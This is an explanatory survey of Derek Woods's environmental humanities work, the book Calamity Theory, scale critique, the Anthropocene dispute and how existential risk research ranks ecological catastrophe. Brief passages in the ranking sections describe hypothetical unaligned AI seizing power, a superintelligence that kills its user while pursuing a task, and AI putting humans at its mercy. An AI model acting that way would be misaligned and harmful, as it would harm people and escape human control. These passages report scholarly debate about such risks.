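# Derek Woods on environmental catastrophe, the Anthropocene and existential risk

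## Derek Woods, Calamity Theory and the two fields it compares

Derek Woods is a scholar of the environmental humanities, which study environmental problems through literature, history, philosophy and cultural theory. He teaches at McMaster University in Canada. In much of his work, he examines what changes, and what people overlook, when they take a concept from one scale and apply it at another, for instance from a single person to a whole species. He calls this method scale critique.

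In 2021 Woods and Joshua Schuster, who teaches English at Western University in Ontario, published *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk*. The book criticizes existential risk studies, a field that grew up around the philosopher Nick Bostrom and studies dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. Schuster and Woods object that the field pays too little attention to extinctions and colonial violence that have already happened. As an alternative they propose an "existential ecology", which starts from species' dependence on one another.

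### Woods and the book

Woods began in forestry and ecology. According to *Derek Woods*, his staff profile at McMaster University, he took a first degree combining English with forest science at the University of British Columbia and a doctorate in English and critical theory at Rice University in Houston. He then spent three years as a postdoctoral fellow at Dartmouth College and two as an assistant professor back at British Columbia before moving to McMaster. He has published in *Forest Ecology and Management* as well as in journals of literary theory. The profile describes the purpose of his work as dialogue between the sciences and humanities "for the sake of anti-capitalist climate politics".

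Woods's unfinished projects include a book called *Scale Critique*. An older UBC profile, *Derek Woods*, mentions a planned study of scales too large or too small for the senses. In a Berlin lecture, *Scale Critique and the Subject of Technoscience* (2025), Woods discussed climate modelling and asked how moving between the scales of weather and climate shapes the scientists who do it.

Woods came to existential risk partly through his doctoral supervisor, Cary Wolfe, a theorist of posthumanism. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, he explained a distinction he took from Wolfe between transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Woods sees in it a wish to separate intelligence from the body and to magnify one human trait, rationality.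 Posthumanists in Wolfe's sense begin by doubting the concept of the human, and think that people are what they are only through their relations with other living things and with their surroundings. Bostrom also uses the word "posthuman", but he means the enhanced beings that transhumanists hope people will become. Woods said he was also interested in existential risk research because of its funding. Technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn of Skype had put millions of dollars into the field, and he thought that studying it would teach him something about the ideology of Silicon Valley.

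The bookseller lists *Calamity Theory* as a 136-page paperback, and the University of Minnesota Press also offers a free online edition under a Creative Commons licence. The book appeared in Forerunners, a series for what the press calls "thought-in-process", written "between fresh ideas and finished books". Schuster and Woods give each of the subtitle's three critiques its own chapter: "Endgame Philosophy", "Probability and Speculation", and "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk".

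The title of the last chapter plays on existentialism, the philosophical tradition concerned with how free and mortal individuals give meaning to their lives. A reviewer for Social Epistemology found it fruitful to use that tradition against Bostrom, but also ironic, because existentialism and existential risk have similar names only by coincidence.

The book's claims belong to both authors. Schuster's name comes first on the title page, and Woods said in the interview that Schuster "really is the first author" and took the lead because of his earlier work on extinction. Woods's articles and interview answers are a better guide to his own views than the book. The interview transcript swaps the two men's names in their opening introductions, so the speaker labelled "Derek Woods" there describes Schuster's job at Western. The labels are correct from the next question onward.

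### Existential risk studies

The field's founding definition comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten (scope) and how badly they would affect each of them (intensity). He left probability as a third dimension, to be laid over the other two. The examples here are his:

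| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable risk is one that its victims can recover from or find ways to cope with, however terrible it is. Bostrom put a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years in the global endurable cell, along with moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity. He added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable, and that such a Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. A risk can be terminal without killing anyone, if it permanently cripples its victims in a way that radically reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to.

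For this reason, only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster is sudden extinction, which he called a "bang". In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a "shriek", people become posthuman, but only in a narrow form that falls far short of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses nearly everything of value. Schuster told The Good Robot that he found the definition of a crunch astonishing. Under that definition, humanity would have suffered an existential disaster even if it lived on for ages in its present form.

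Bostrom uses probability to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. This rule is reasonable for anyone who has to decide under uncertainty. It also allows the field to include dangers that nobody has observed, and his list of possible bangs includes the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

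In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024), who have both worked in the field, trace its beginning as a unified body of research to Bostrom's paper. They divide its history up to 2020 into three waves, but warn that the waves overlap and that many scholars have moved between them.

Two values, transhumanism and total utilitarianism, shaped the early years. Total utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it increases the total well-being in the universe, so each additional happy person counts as a gain. Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds 10¹³ stars, and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people per century, and he arrived at some 10³⁸ if minds could run on computers. Compared with such totals, the deaths of millions matter very little as long as someone survives to carry on. Bostrom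 wrote that the worst wars and epidemics so far, though tragic for those they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Beard and Torres took their title from that line.

After 2009 the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their time and money, brought the field new people and far more funding. Its members did not have to be transhumanists, but many accepted longtermism, the view that the far future deserves priority because most of the people who will ever live may live then. They looked for causes that were important, tractable and neglected, and many chose artificial intelligence because climate change already had plenty of people working on it. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who later estimated the probability of various dangers in *The Precipice* (2020), belongs to this period.

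The most recent wave is the closest to environmental science. Its researchers study how food supplies, ecosystems and institutions fail together, whereas earlier work mostly traced one cause to one catastrophe. An early example is a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, which combined existential risk with the idea of planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's systems remain safe for people. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, made a criticism that could largely have come from an environmental humanist. She complained that her colleagues preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, and neglected slow, messy ones such as soil erosion and the loss of biodiversity.

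The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed on April 16, 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. In a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Oxford confirmed the closure and credited the institute with an important contribution. The research continues at other universities, at nonprofits and inside AI companies.

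Woods said in the interview that the field was changing fast and that *Calamity Theory* concentrates on "the early model" and its philosophical roots. He added that many people who now work under the same name do something more like "policy relevant risk analysis" and have little use for the extreme version. This is a large concession, because an objection to Bostrom's dream of posthuman galaxies does not apply to a conservation biologist who studies how a famine might spread.

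But the early model was still in use when the book came out. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's definition perhaps the most canonical, and guess that longtermist effective altruists made up a large share of the field's scholars, maybe a significant majority. Woods added that the popular lectures and magazine articles mostly present the original philosophy. So the book criticizes views that people did hold, though its target is narrower than its subtitle suggests.

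### The environmental humanities and the Anthropocene

People tend to think of environmental research as measurement: temperatures, parts per million of carbon, counts of threatened species. McMaster University's *Humanities researchers working at the intersection of social challenges and the environment* describes the other approach, which brings culture, history and philosophy to the same problems. In practice this often means close attention to words and stories. Bostrom's "bang" and "whimper", for example, come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", and the interviewers wanted to know what happens to a poem about spiritual emptiness when a philosopher uses it to label kinds of extinction. (Schuster liked the inventiveness but doubted that the labels were much help.)

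The field regularly studies stories about the end of the world. Woods cited the Indigenous environmental scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that white settlers have only now begun to fear an apocalypse, when Indigenous peoples have been living through the end of their worlds for centuries because of colonialism. Bostrom, by contrast, writes mostly about disasters that have yet to happen. Bould's (2023) review of *Calamity Theory* in the journal *American Literary History* opens with a list of things already going wrong, among them melting glaciers, depleted soils and a sixth mass extinction that "continues apace".

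Humanists and Earth scientists' most common shared term for this situation is "Anthropocene", the proposed name for a geological epoch marked by human effects on the Earth. Paul Crutzen and Eugene Stoermer gave the term its modern sense around 2000, to draw attention to the extent of human influence on the planet. Making it an official epoch was harder, because geologists divide time by boundaries they can find in layers of rock and sediment. A working group took this on in 2009 and eventually proposed a start in 1952, when plutonium from nuclear weapons tests appears in the bed of Crawford Lake, Ontario.

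The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, the responsible body, rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four on March 4, 2024, as the philosopher of science José Luis Granados Mateo recounts in Mapping Ignorance's *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (2026). He counts three abstentions, while IBB-CSIC (2024), the Botanical Institute of Barcelona, gives two, which fits its figure of 18 members. On either count, the proposal fell far short of the 60 percent it needed. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) approved the result in a statement of March 20, 2024, and officially we still live in the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago. In their joint statement, the IUGS and its commission on stratigraphy (ICS) nevertheless call the Anthropocene "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

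Few of the geologists involved doubted the human impact. Some who voted no would rather call the Anthropocene an event, like the rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere, because an event can unfold over a long time and begin at different moments in different places. Jeong Jong-o (2026) reports in *The Anthropocene Began in 1952* that in September 2026 an international group again proposed 1952 as the start of the epoch, arguing that a looser definition hides how sharply the recent changes differ from older ones. The following month Jürgen Renn and three colleagues called for an independent review of the vote. The decision still stands, and Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *The Battle over the Anthropocene Is Renewed* that those who took part in it insist they kept to the rules.

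The vote settles little for Woods, because he asks about the informal term, especially the "human" in it. His answer depends on scale variance, the claim that physical constraints differ across scales.

The two fields disagree about what makes a catastrophe matter most. Bostrom's test is whether intelligent life keeps its long-term future, so the loss of species, or even of whole peoples, can count as a setback from which humanity recovers. Schuster and Woods think this is a bad measure because it gives such losses so little weight.

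## Scale critique and the question of who causes the Anthropocene

The word "Anthropocene" contains *anthropos*, Greek for "human being", so people who use it seem to hold humanity as a whole responsible. In *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene*, Woods (2014) argued that this is a mistake about scale. People imagine the human species as a single person, enlarged to the size of the planet, who burns coal and clears forests. Woods denied that the species, imagined this way, is the "subject" of the Anthropocene, meaning the agent behind it. His argument starts from physics and ends in politics, and the step between them needs the most care.

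### Scale variance

Woods's first concept is scale variance, the differences in physical constraints that produce "disjunctures among scales". He explains it with examples from biology, ecology and engineering.

A standard illustration, which goes back to Galileo, is an animal that doubles in length while keeping its shape. Its width and height double too, so its weight rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). But the strength of a leg bone depends on its cross-sectional area, which rises only fourfold (2 × 2), so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. In general, an animal *k* times as long has *k*³ times the weight and *k*² times the bone area, so the load on each square centimetre is *k* times as great. To bring the load back to normal, the doubled animal would need bones about 2.8 times as thick as the original's, which would change its shape. This is one reason elephants have thicker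 legs for their size than gazelles do.

Scale variance is the opposite of self-similarity, the property of fractals, whose patterns look alike at every magnification. Woods also contrasts it with the "smooth zoom effect" in *Powers of Ten*, a 1977 short film by the designers Charles and Ray Eames. The camera starts on two people at a picnic, pulls back until the whole universe is in view, then returns and continues inward to the nucleus of a carbon atom. The camera seems to travel through one continuous space, and viewers could easily conclude that only the magnification changes.

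The physical constraints on living things change greatly with size. Zachary Horton, in *The Cosmic Zoom* (2021), a history of films and books that zoom between scales, quotes the biologist D'Arcy Thompson on three creatures of different sizes. Gravity is the main constraint on a human being, while a water beetle's survival depends on the surface of the pond. Gravity hardly affects a bacterium, which is constrained instead by the stickiness of the liquid and the jostling of molecules. Woods uses the term "scale domain" for a range of sizes within which the same constraints hold.

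The film's zoom is still useful because it at least puts scales in order, and most of the scales that matter in the Anthropocene lie beyond anyone's direct experience, as Paul Edwards notes in *Space, Time, Mass*. In a 2017 chapter on *Powers of Ten*, Woods offered two readings of the film. On the critical reading, people can't help picturing atoms in human terms. On the more speculative reading, objects from nonhuman scale domains leave traces that partly make up the world people experience.

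### From one person to humanity

A similar problem arises if we scale up a person instead of an animal. One person drives a car, emits carbon dioxide and could decide to drive less, but it is a mistake to enlarge this person to eight billion and conclude that "humanity emits too much and should decide to stop".

Carbon dioxide emissions can be added up tonne by tonne, since no square-cube law applies to them, but the total doesn't show who emits what. If one person emits 91 tonnes a year and nine others emit one tonne each, the total is 100 tonnes and the average is ten, though nobody emits close to ten. Unlike emissions, the ability to decide can't be added up. Ten people who have never met can each choose to drive less, but they can't choose anything together. *geo-*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Ctrl-Z*, describes the error as translating "aggregated activity" into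 "coordinated action".

The physics of bones gives Woods a model of how enlarging a thing can change the way it works. Whether agency survives enlargement is a question for historians and social theorists, so he also needs an argument about society. He argues that smoothly scaled ideas of the human bring back an old opposition between nature and culture, and that this "mystifies the causes of climate change". If warming results from the kind of animal we are, there seems to be less reason to ask about oil companies or empires.

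Woods attributes the Anthropocene to "terraforming assemblages" of humans, nonhuman species and technical systems rather than to the human species. Terraforming is a science fiction term for making a planet habitable for people, and Woods applies it to what is happening to the Earth. An assemblage is a collection of different things that together have effects none of them would have alone, and no member controls the whole. Beef production would be an example, since it involves ranchers, cattle, the methane-producing microbes in the cattle's stomachs, bulldozers, refrigerated ships and bank loans. These parts operate at very different scales, from microbes measured in thousandths of a millimetre to ships that cross oceans, and the effect on the climate comes from all of them together.

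The anthropologist Anna Tsing and her co-authors study similar mixtures. Tsing, Deger and colleagues point out that global trade moves so many living "hitchhikers" that some are bound to harm the ecosystems they reach. They want the process under study, rather than a framework chosen beforehand, to determine the scale of analysis.

### Chakrabarty's case for "species"

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty makes the best-known case for the word "species" in his 2009 essay *The climate of history*. He argues that historians since the Enlightenment have told the human story mostly as one about freedom, and failed to notice that the processes that made people freer were also giving them the power to alter the planet. He adds that some natural conditions work like "boundary parameters of human existence" and that everyone depends on them, whatever their politics or income.

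Chakrabarty argues that a history of capitalism can't explain why those conditions matter so much. The explanation requires a much longer history of how forms of life depend on one another and on a fairly stable climate. He therefore offers "species" as a placeholder name for a universal human history that people glimpse when they are in danger.

Chakrabarty anticipated the objection that the poor, who emit little, should not come under the same word as the rich nations and classes that did most of the damage. He responds by keeping both stories. According to the summary of the Polish translation, *Klimat historii. Cztery tezy*, global histories of capital need a species history to supplement them. In a later passage, which the editors quote in *Life, Re-Scaled*, a collection on biology in recent literature and theatre, he calls for "multiple-track narratives" that follow both people who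 care about justice and a species that has become a geophysical force and, as such, has no sense of justice. This view is much subtler than the idea of humanity as a single giant person, which Woods attacks.

Other critics name a different cause. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek blames capital, and the historian Jason Moore would rename the epoch the Capitalocene. Timothy Morton, a literary theorist, replies that humans made the Anthropocene, "not bacteria, not lemons". More recently, Delestrade (2026), in *Universality in the Climate Catastrophe*, argued that Chakrabarty's weakness is his thin account of the particular, not his use of a universal category as such.

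Morton's remark is awkward for Woods, whose assemblages do include bacteria. A microbe in a cow's stomach helps to cause warming, but nobody can hold it responsible. Woods wants an anti-capitalist climate politics, so he presumably doesn't want to spread the blame so widely that an oil company's share disappears. But he can't determine who should be held responsible for warming just by listing everything that contributes to it. He also needs a theory of power, and he could accept much of Moore's.

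### *The Human Planet*

Woods (2020) applied these ideas in his review of *The Human Planet*, a history of the Anthropocene by the scientists Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin. He summed up the humanities' quarrel with the term by writing that "there is no universal human; we may be a species". In history and culture, he argued, "we" are many fragmentary worlds that flows of energy, capital, data and life have thrown together. So he accepts that humans are a biological species but objects to treating the species as a single actor in history.

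A case in the book shows why this matters. Lewis and Maslin propose that the Anthropocene might begin with a dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide that followed the European invasion of the Americas. Up to 76 million people died there between 1493 and 1650, many from smallpox and other diseases to which they had no immunity. Forest grew back over their fields, and on this theory the new trees absorbed enough carbon dioxide to cause the dip.

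Some people invaded the lands of others, and carbon dioxide fell because the people they invaded died. It would be grotesque to say that "the human species" lowered it. Woods doesn't use the word "assemblage" in the review, but it fits this mixture of ships, soldiers, viruses and trees much better than "species" does.

Woods also reports two opposite views of such histories. The geographer Kathryn Yusoff objects even to Lewis and Maslin's term "exchange" for the movement of organisms between continents, because it hides colonial violence in a story of progress. The Australian philosopher Clive Hamilton holds that from the standpoint of the Earth system there are no nations or races, only humans "with more or less power to disturb it". Woods places Lewis and Maslin somewhere between Yusoff and Hamilton.

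Lewis and Maslin themselves deny that a single entity called humanity drives the changes. They describe human societies as "complex adaptive systems" with many interacting parts. Woods observes that they keep zooming between details, such as ice cores and domesticated crops, and the feedbacks and tipping points of the whole planet. He finds this instructive because it shows how they decide which events changed the Earth system and which stayed local. But he questions their assumption that the language of complex systems can explain all of human history without losing anything. He is also uneasy about their phrase "the functioning of the Earth system", since machines and organs have functions because they serve some goal, and it is hard to say what the Earth's goal would be.

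### Scale in time

*Scale Critique for the Anthropocene, Part Two* (Woods, 2022) extended the method from space to time. Woods argues that time has scale domains too, whereas people tend to imagine deep time, the immense span of the Earth's history, as awe-inspiring, numerical and continuous, much like space in *Powers of Ten*. His second concept of scale critique is the fit, good or bad, between such a domain and the timeframe of a story. He develops it by reading the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould alongside *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about Onkalo, a store for nuclear waste deep in the Finnish bedrock. He had already written about the film in *Geomedia and Michael Madsen's Into Eternity* (2021).

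Nuclear waste is a good test because its timescale is so definite. The store has to last about 100,000 years. Plutonium-239, one of the long-lived substances in spent fuel, has a half-life of roughly 24,000 years, so about 6 percent will be left at the end of that period. A story that runs from one election to the next, or even one that covers the whole life of a modern state, fits badly because it ends while the waste is still dangerous. "Eternity" is also a bad fit, since the plutonium disappears at a known rate.

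More broadly, Woods criticizes the "timelessness" he finds in ideologies of extinction. He thinks domains of time counter it because they are finite and specific. Someone who pictures extinction as an endless void can avoid asking what is dying out and how long it will take.

The idea of fit is less precise than scale variance, though. Engineers can calculate the load on a bone, but whether a timeframe suits a story depends partly on what the storyteller is trying to explain. A four-year frame would suit a film about how Finnish politicians approved the store.

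### The human scale

In his Berlin lecture of May 2025, Woods found a fault in scale critique. His main example was the climate model. Modellers divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculate its state forward in time steps. They represent anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, with a parameter that approximates its average effect. A finer grid shows more detail but requires far more computing. Halving the spacing in all three directions produces eight times as many cells and usually means shortening the time step as well.

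Drawing on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, Woods suggested that the tension between weather and climate helps form modellers as scientists. He said scale theorists have taken for granted that the human subject is whole. They contrast "the human scale" with imperceptible, nonhuman things.

This corrects the earlier work. If there is no universal human, there is probably no single human scale either. A farmer looking at the sky and a modeller looking at a century of simulated rainfall are both human, but their instruments give them access to very different things.

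### Objections from other scale theorists

The bone example raises a difficulty for Woods. An animal that grows by 1 percent puts 1 percent more load on its bones, and the load keeps rising in proportion, without a sudden jump, as the animal grows. Scale variance alone therefore doesn't divide the world into separate domains. That takes a further fact, such as a size at which the bones break, or one at which gravity overtakes surface tension as the main danger to an insect. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad argues in *Meeting the Universe Halfway* that the universe has no separate scale domains at all.

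Horton takes a middle position, arguing that matter does behave differently at different sizes, but that people and their instruments decide where one scale stops and the next begins. Gold is yellow in a ring and can be red or green at the nanoscale, but the nanoscale became a field of study only because people built the microscopes for it. He quotes with approval Woods's question "Is the concept of the human scalable?", but goes further, proposing to start from scale and ask how "the human" emerges from it. Woods came to a similar view in Berlin. Horton also complains that critics of *Powers of Ten* have judged the film's apparent ideology without asking how it was made. His own research found sharp disagreements among its makers, and he thinks the finished version still shows traces of them.

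Woods also distrusts synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for a whole. *Life, Re-Scaled* quotes his complaint that writers on ecology "keep reinventing the wheel of the larger-scale organism". Joshua DiCaglio, another scale theorist, also thinks synecdoche wrongly squeezes a large-scale view into a small-scale object. Woods is more hopeful about a figure he calls scala, which replaces one object with another at least a degree of magnitude larger or smaller, as when a writer describes an ecosystem as a terrarium.

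But a part can stand for a whole without resembling it. In "all hands on deck", "hands" means sailors, though sailors don't look like hands. A campaign can use a flooded island to represent a warming planet without implying that the whole planet is about to flood. These examples are a good argument against a general ban on synecdoche, but they do little to defend "the species" as Woods describes it, because that image depends on resemblance. It presents humanity as acting the way a person does.

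### The species as victim

Even if the human species didn't cause the Anthropocene, it can still be a victim of it, because a victim doesn't have to have done anything. The dodo, for example, caused none of the events that wiped it out. Extinction also happens only to a species or some other group, not to an individual. By Woods's own reasoning, it is something new that appears at the larger scale, so scale critique gives us a reason to keep the word "species" when we discuss extinction.

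Chakrabarty's best arguments belong to this side of the matter because they concern the conditions that all human life depends on, so he and Woods disagree less than they seem to. The trouble starts when the species takes on other roles. People who share a danger don't automatically become a group that can act, yet in Chakrabarty's essay, as *geo-* points out, the species begins as an unwitting cause and ends up as a worldwide "us" that is supposed to respond.

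"Species" also describes the victims of a catastrophe badly, unless the catastrophe is extinction. Tens of millions of people died in the Americas and whole civilizations collapsed, but *Homo sapiens* was never close to dying out, so anyone who asks only whether the species survived will hardly notice what happened.

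## How existential risk research ranks ecological catastrophe

Existential risk researchers rank most environmental damage far below the dangers of new technology. Bostrom defined the categories for this ranking in 2002, and Toby Ord published the best-known probabilities in *The Precipice* in 2020. Schuster and Woods object mainly to the categories, but other critics think the probabilities are wrong too.

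### Bostrom's lists

Bostrom classed moderate warming and threats to biodiversity as endurable, since humanity could recover from them. But the environment also appears in three places among his existential risks.

Runaway global warming, in which heating feeds on itself as it may have done on Venus, is a "bang". Bostrom ordered the eleven bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and put this one last, just below an asteroid impact. The shutdown of a simulated universe came third. He hoped people would have the technology to counteract runaway warming in time. He left the loss of biodiversity off the list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely to kill everyone. Ecological destruction is a possible "crunch", because the survivors of some other cataclysm might find the easily mined coal, oil and metals gone and never rebuild an industrial society. A fundamentalist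 ecological movement that took over the world and stopped technological progress would also be a crunch.

### Ord's probabilities

Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy "humanity's longterm potential". That covers extinction, but also a collapse or a tyranny with no way back. These are some of his estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Cause | Chance |
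|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including others not shown | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI roughly means systems whose goals conflict with ours. On these figures, AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change (1/10 divided by 1/1,000), and engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous. AI accounts for about 60 percent of the total risk, and the two environmental rows together for just over 1 percent.

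Woods gave a different number on The Good Robot, where he said that some people put the chance of AI driving humans extinct this century at one in six. One in six is Ord's estimate for all causes combined, and it includes catastrophes short of extinction. The error barely affects Woods's argument, since AI ranks as the largest risk either way.

Ord warned that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by an admirer of the book. If the risk from climate change is 3 in 1,000 and the risk from AI is 1 in 30, the ratio between them falls to about 11. If they are 1 in 3,000 and 3 in 10, it rises to 900. AI therefore ranks above climate change throughout Ord's margin of error, though the post's writer found that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. The writer also couldn't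 tell whether "unaligned AI" covered only machines that seize power or also obedient machines used by bad people.

A bigger problem is that a table like this has to list each catastrophe under one cause. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Ord said that climate change matters even more as a risk factor, making other disasters more likely, than as a direct threat. If a drought led to a war in which one side released an engineered virus, the resulting catastrophe would presumably be classified as an engineered pandemic.

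Ord didn't give Fitch a figure for the indirect effect of climate change, but even one percent of the total risk would be 1 in 600, more than the 1 in 1,000 in the climate row. For comparison, he thought that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of all existential risk. The climate row on its own therefore understates how much Ord worries about climate change.

### Intelligence as the thing to protect

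Schuster and Woods (2021) object to Bostrom's concern for "Earth-originating intelligent life" in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of their book. They complain that he never really defines intelligence, puts some trust in IQ tests, and ignores animals and ecosystems unless they affect the prospects of humans or posthumans. They draw on the theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom's approach ends up ranking lives by intelligence and treating some as less worthy than others. She adds that he overlooks the long history of violence by supposedly more intelligent people.

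Bostrom's paper contains some evidence for this worry. Another of his possible crunches is "dysgenic" pressure, in which less intellectually accomplished people have more children until humanity evolves into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He set the idea aside because evolution works too slowly to matter here and IQ scores had been rising, but he still thought it belonged on a list of threats to humanity's future.

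But intelligence can't be the only thing Bostrom values. His fourth "bang" is a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. That machine would be far more intelligent than anyone alive, yet he counts the outcome as a disaster. He wants a future that is good for the intelligent beings in it. This answers the charge that he would trade people for brainpower. But the machine would also wipe out every other species, and by his definition that would make the disaster no worse.

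### Warming, pandemics and genocide

Schuster and Woods also write that global heating and the Covid pandemic "would not count for Bostrom as properly existential risks". They are right about Covid and about moderate warming. Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), an update to his book, that Covid was not an existential risk. But their claim is too broad if it covers all pandemics and all global heating, because Bostrom's bangs include naturally occurring disease and runaway warming. Bostrom also did not use "endurable" to mean acceptable.

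How people use the category may matter more than the label. Ord looked at Covid largely for what it could teach about worse catastrophes. He wrote that it exposed weak health institutions and made global catastrophe easier to imagine, but that Britain and America then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Schuster and Woods are more interested in how people got through Covid, and they credit practices of care, along with technology, with making recent catastrophes survivable. A health ministry could use both kinds of advice, but a donor who funds only existential risks might fund only work that follows Ord's.

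Woods complained in the interview that the field's early thinkers treat past atrocities, including genocide, as "blips along the way" to greater intelligence. Bostrom's word was "ripples", and he wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics had not significantly changed total human suffering or happiness. But he agrees that a people destroyed by genocide does not recover, since he classed genocide as terminal for its victims and gave the annihilation of several Native American nations as his example.

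Part of this disagreement is about what "existential" means. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, distinguishes existential risk to the species from existential risk to a community, and says that settler colonialism is clearly the latter for the Indigenous cultures it threatens. Adopting his terms could settle this part of the disagreement.

They would still disagree about value. Bostrom's figure for a humanity spread across the stars is 10²³ people per century. For a total utilitarian, raising the probability of one such century by one in a billion is therefore worth 10¹⁴ lives, which is hundreds of times the number of people ever born and more than any genocide in history could outweigh. Schuster and Woods think a method that gives this answer is mistaken, and better probability estimates would not change their minds.

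### Machines and animals

AI researchers use "value alignment" for the problem of getting machines to act on human values. Schuster and Woods remark that this seems to have "a higher priority than value alignment with animals", by which they mean how people treat other species. Schuster added on the podcast that our conflicts with animals should be a key source for anyone trying to foresee conflicts with AI.

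Ord made a similar comparison when he told Fitch that chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but live at the mercy of humans, because humans are more intelligent and better at cooperating. He worries that advanced AI could put us in the chimpanzees' position. This argument draws on the history that Schuster and Woods accuse the field of neglecting. Ord uses that history to warn humans, while Schuster and Woods also want people to treat chimpanzees better.

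People can pursue both aims, but only one can rank highly under Bostrom's or Ord's definition of existential risk. Cruelty to animals, on any scale, counts as an existential risk only if it also damages the human future.

The technical problem has changed since the book came out. In 2024 Ord noted that language models trained on a vast amount of human writing had replaced game-playing programs, which knew nothing of human values, as the leading AI systems. He said the difficulty was therefore now "making them care" about ethics rather than teaching them what it is. He expected people to build powerful agents out of these models, and companies have since done so. This strengthens the point about animals, because human writing records how people treat less intelligent creatures, and a machine that copied our conduct faithfully would copy that too.

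### Superintelligence as danger and goal

Woods told the podcast that superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem". Bostrom fears it could kill everyone, but according to Schuster and Woods, he finds it too promising not to develop because it might cure diseases and manage the climate.

People can want something dangerous without contradiction, as they want air travel and fear crashes. But a country can give up air travel, while permanently giving up the posthuman future could count as one of the existential risks Bostrom calls crunches. These even include "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman future proves too difficult.

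Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. By the same logic, Kemp (2023) argues in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, people who limited their economies to stay within planetary boundaries, and so never reached the technological future Bostrom has in mind, would also have caused an existential catastrophe, though many environmentalists would call that outcome a success.

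Ord's definition is more open. He would leave the question of what humanity's potential is to a "Long Reflection", a worldwide philosophical discussion that would begin after the worst dangers have passed and might last centuries. Kemp objects that researchers then have to measure threats to a potential they can't define until the threats are gone.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying the likelihood of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of what would be bad about extinction and which kinds of society are worth having. This seems sensible, because a transhumanist and an environmental humanist could then look at the same estimate of the risk from climate change and argue about what to do with it.

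### Could ecological collapse cause extinction?

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviewed the evidence on what could cause human extinction. He expects biodiversity loss to do great harm, but found that the literature doesn't describe a direct path from it to extinction. He also knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause. Whether climate change could cause extinction is still disputed.

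The evidence on AI, by contrast, is informed opinion about an event with no precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something equally bad. He thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures, too, as partly guesswork. AI ranks above climate change because experts can imagine more direct ways for it to kill everyone, and nobody has data on how often such things happen.

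Some dangers are both technological and ecological. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Predators might be unable to eat them, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. If they escaped and spread, they would cause an ecological catastrophe.

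The conservation group EcoResilience Initiative makes the bluntest case that ecological collapse would not cause human extinction in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*. The group estimates how many species humanity needs by counting those required for each basic service, such as fixing nitrogen, and multiplying by the number of biomes on Earth. The result is 7,480 species with 85 biomes and 81,500 with 500, both under 1 percent of all living species. The group also argues that ruined landscapes, from volcanic slopes to forests sprayed with Agent Orange, have tended to recover without causing neighbouring ecosystems to decline.

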